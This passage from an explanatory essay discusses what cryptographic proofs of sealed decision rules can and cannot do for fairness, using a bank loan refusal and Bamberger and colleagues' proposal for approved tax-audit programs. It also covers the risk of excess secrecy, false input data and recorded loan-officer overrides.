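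The proof would still make the injustice easier to establish later. If a court opened the commitment, the bank could not claim that it had used some other rule or that the phones were a programmer's mistake in one case. But this helps only if somebody has grounds to ask for the rule, and many valid proofs might make that less likely by giving an impression of fairness.

A better answer is to have someone judge the rule before the bank seals it. Bamberger and colleagues suggest this for tax audits. A review board would publish its criteria for an acceptable audit program, and every audit would come with a proof that an approved program had selected the taxpayer. The program would stay secret. A banking regulator could do the same and reject the rule about phones. Without the proof, an organisation could get one program approved and then run another. Something similar has happened in American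 elections, where some officials, under pressure to fix faults or add features, have used updated voting software that nobody had certified.

Bamberger and colleagues also warn that proofs that are easy to produce could encourage too much secrecy. An organisation that would once have handed over its records might offer a narrow proof instead, and outsiders would lose the chance to notice problems they had not thought to ask about. Where there is no good reason for secrecy, the bank should publish its rule and use the proof only to show that it applied the rule.

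Proofs also don't show that the inputs are true. If the missed payment in the woman's file belongs to a stranger, the bank can still prove that its rule refuses people with such a file. Bamberger and colleagues call a proof run on false data meaningless for the legal question. A guarantee that the data are accurate has to come from elsewhere, such as an independent audit, existing records or penalties for lying.

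The commitment does give the woman something definite to dispute, because the bank can't alter the file undetected after she complains. A credit agency could also sign the records it supplies, so that she would know which agency reported the missed payment. The signature would not show whether the report was correct. To show that she paid, she needs a bank statement and someone at the bank who will look at it.

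A sealed rule also cannot consider facts that nobody thought to record, such as a hospital stay that caused the applicant's missed payment. Fixing the rule in advance makes it harder to change in time to include them. The bank could let a loan officer overrule the program and record each time this happens. The proof would then show that an officer made the final decision, but not whether the officer had listened to the applicant.
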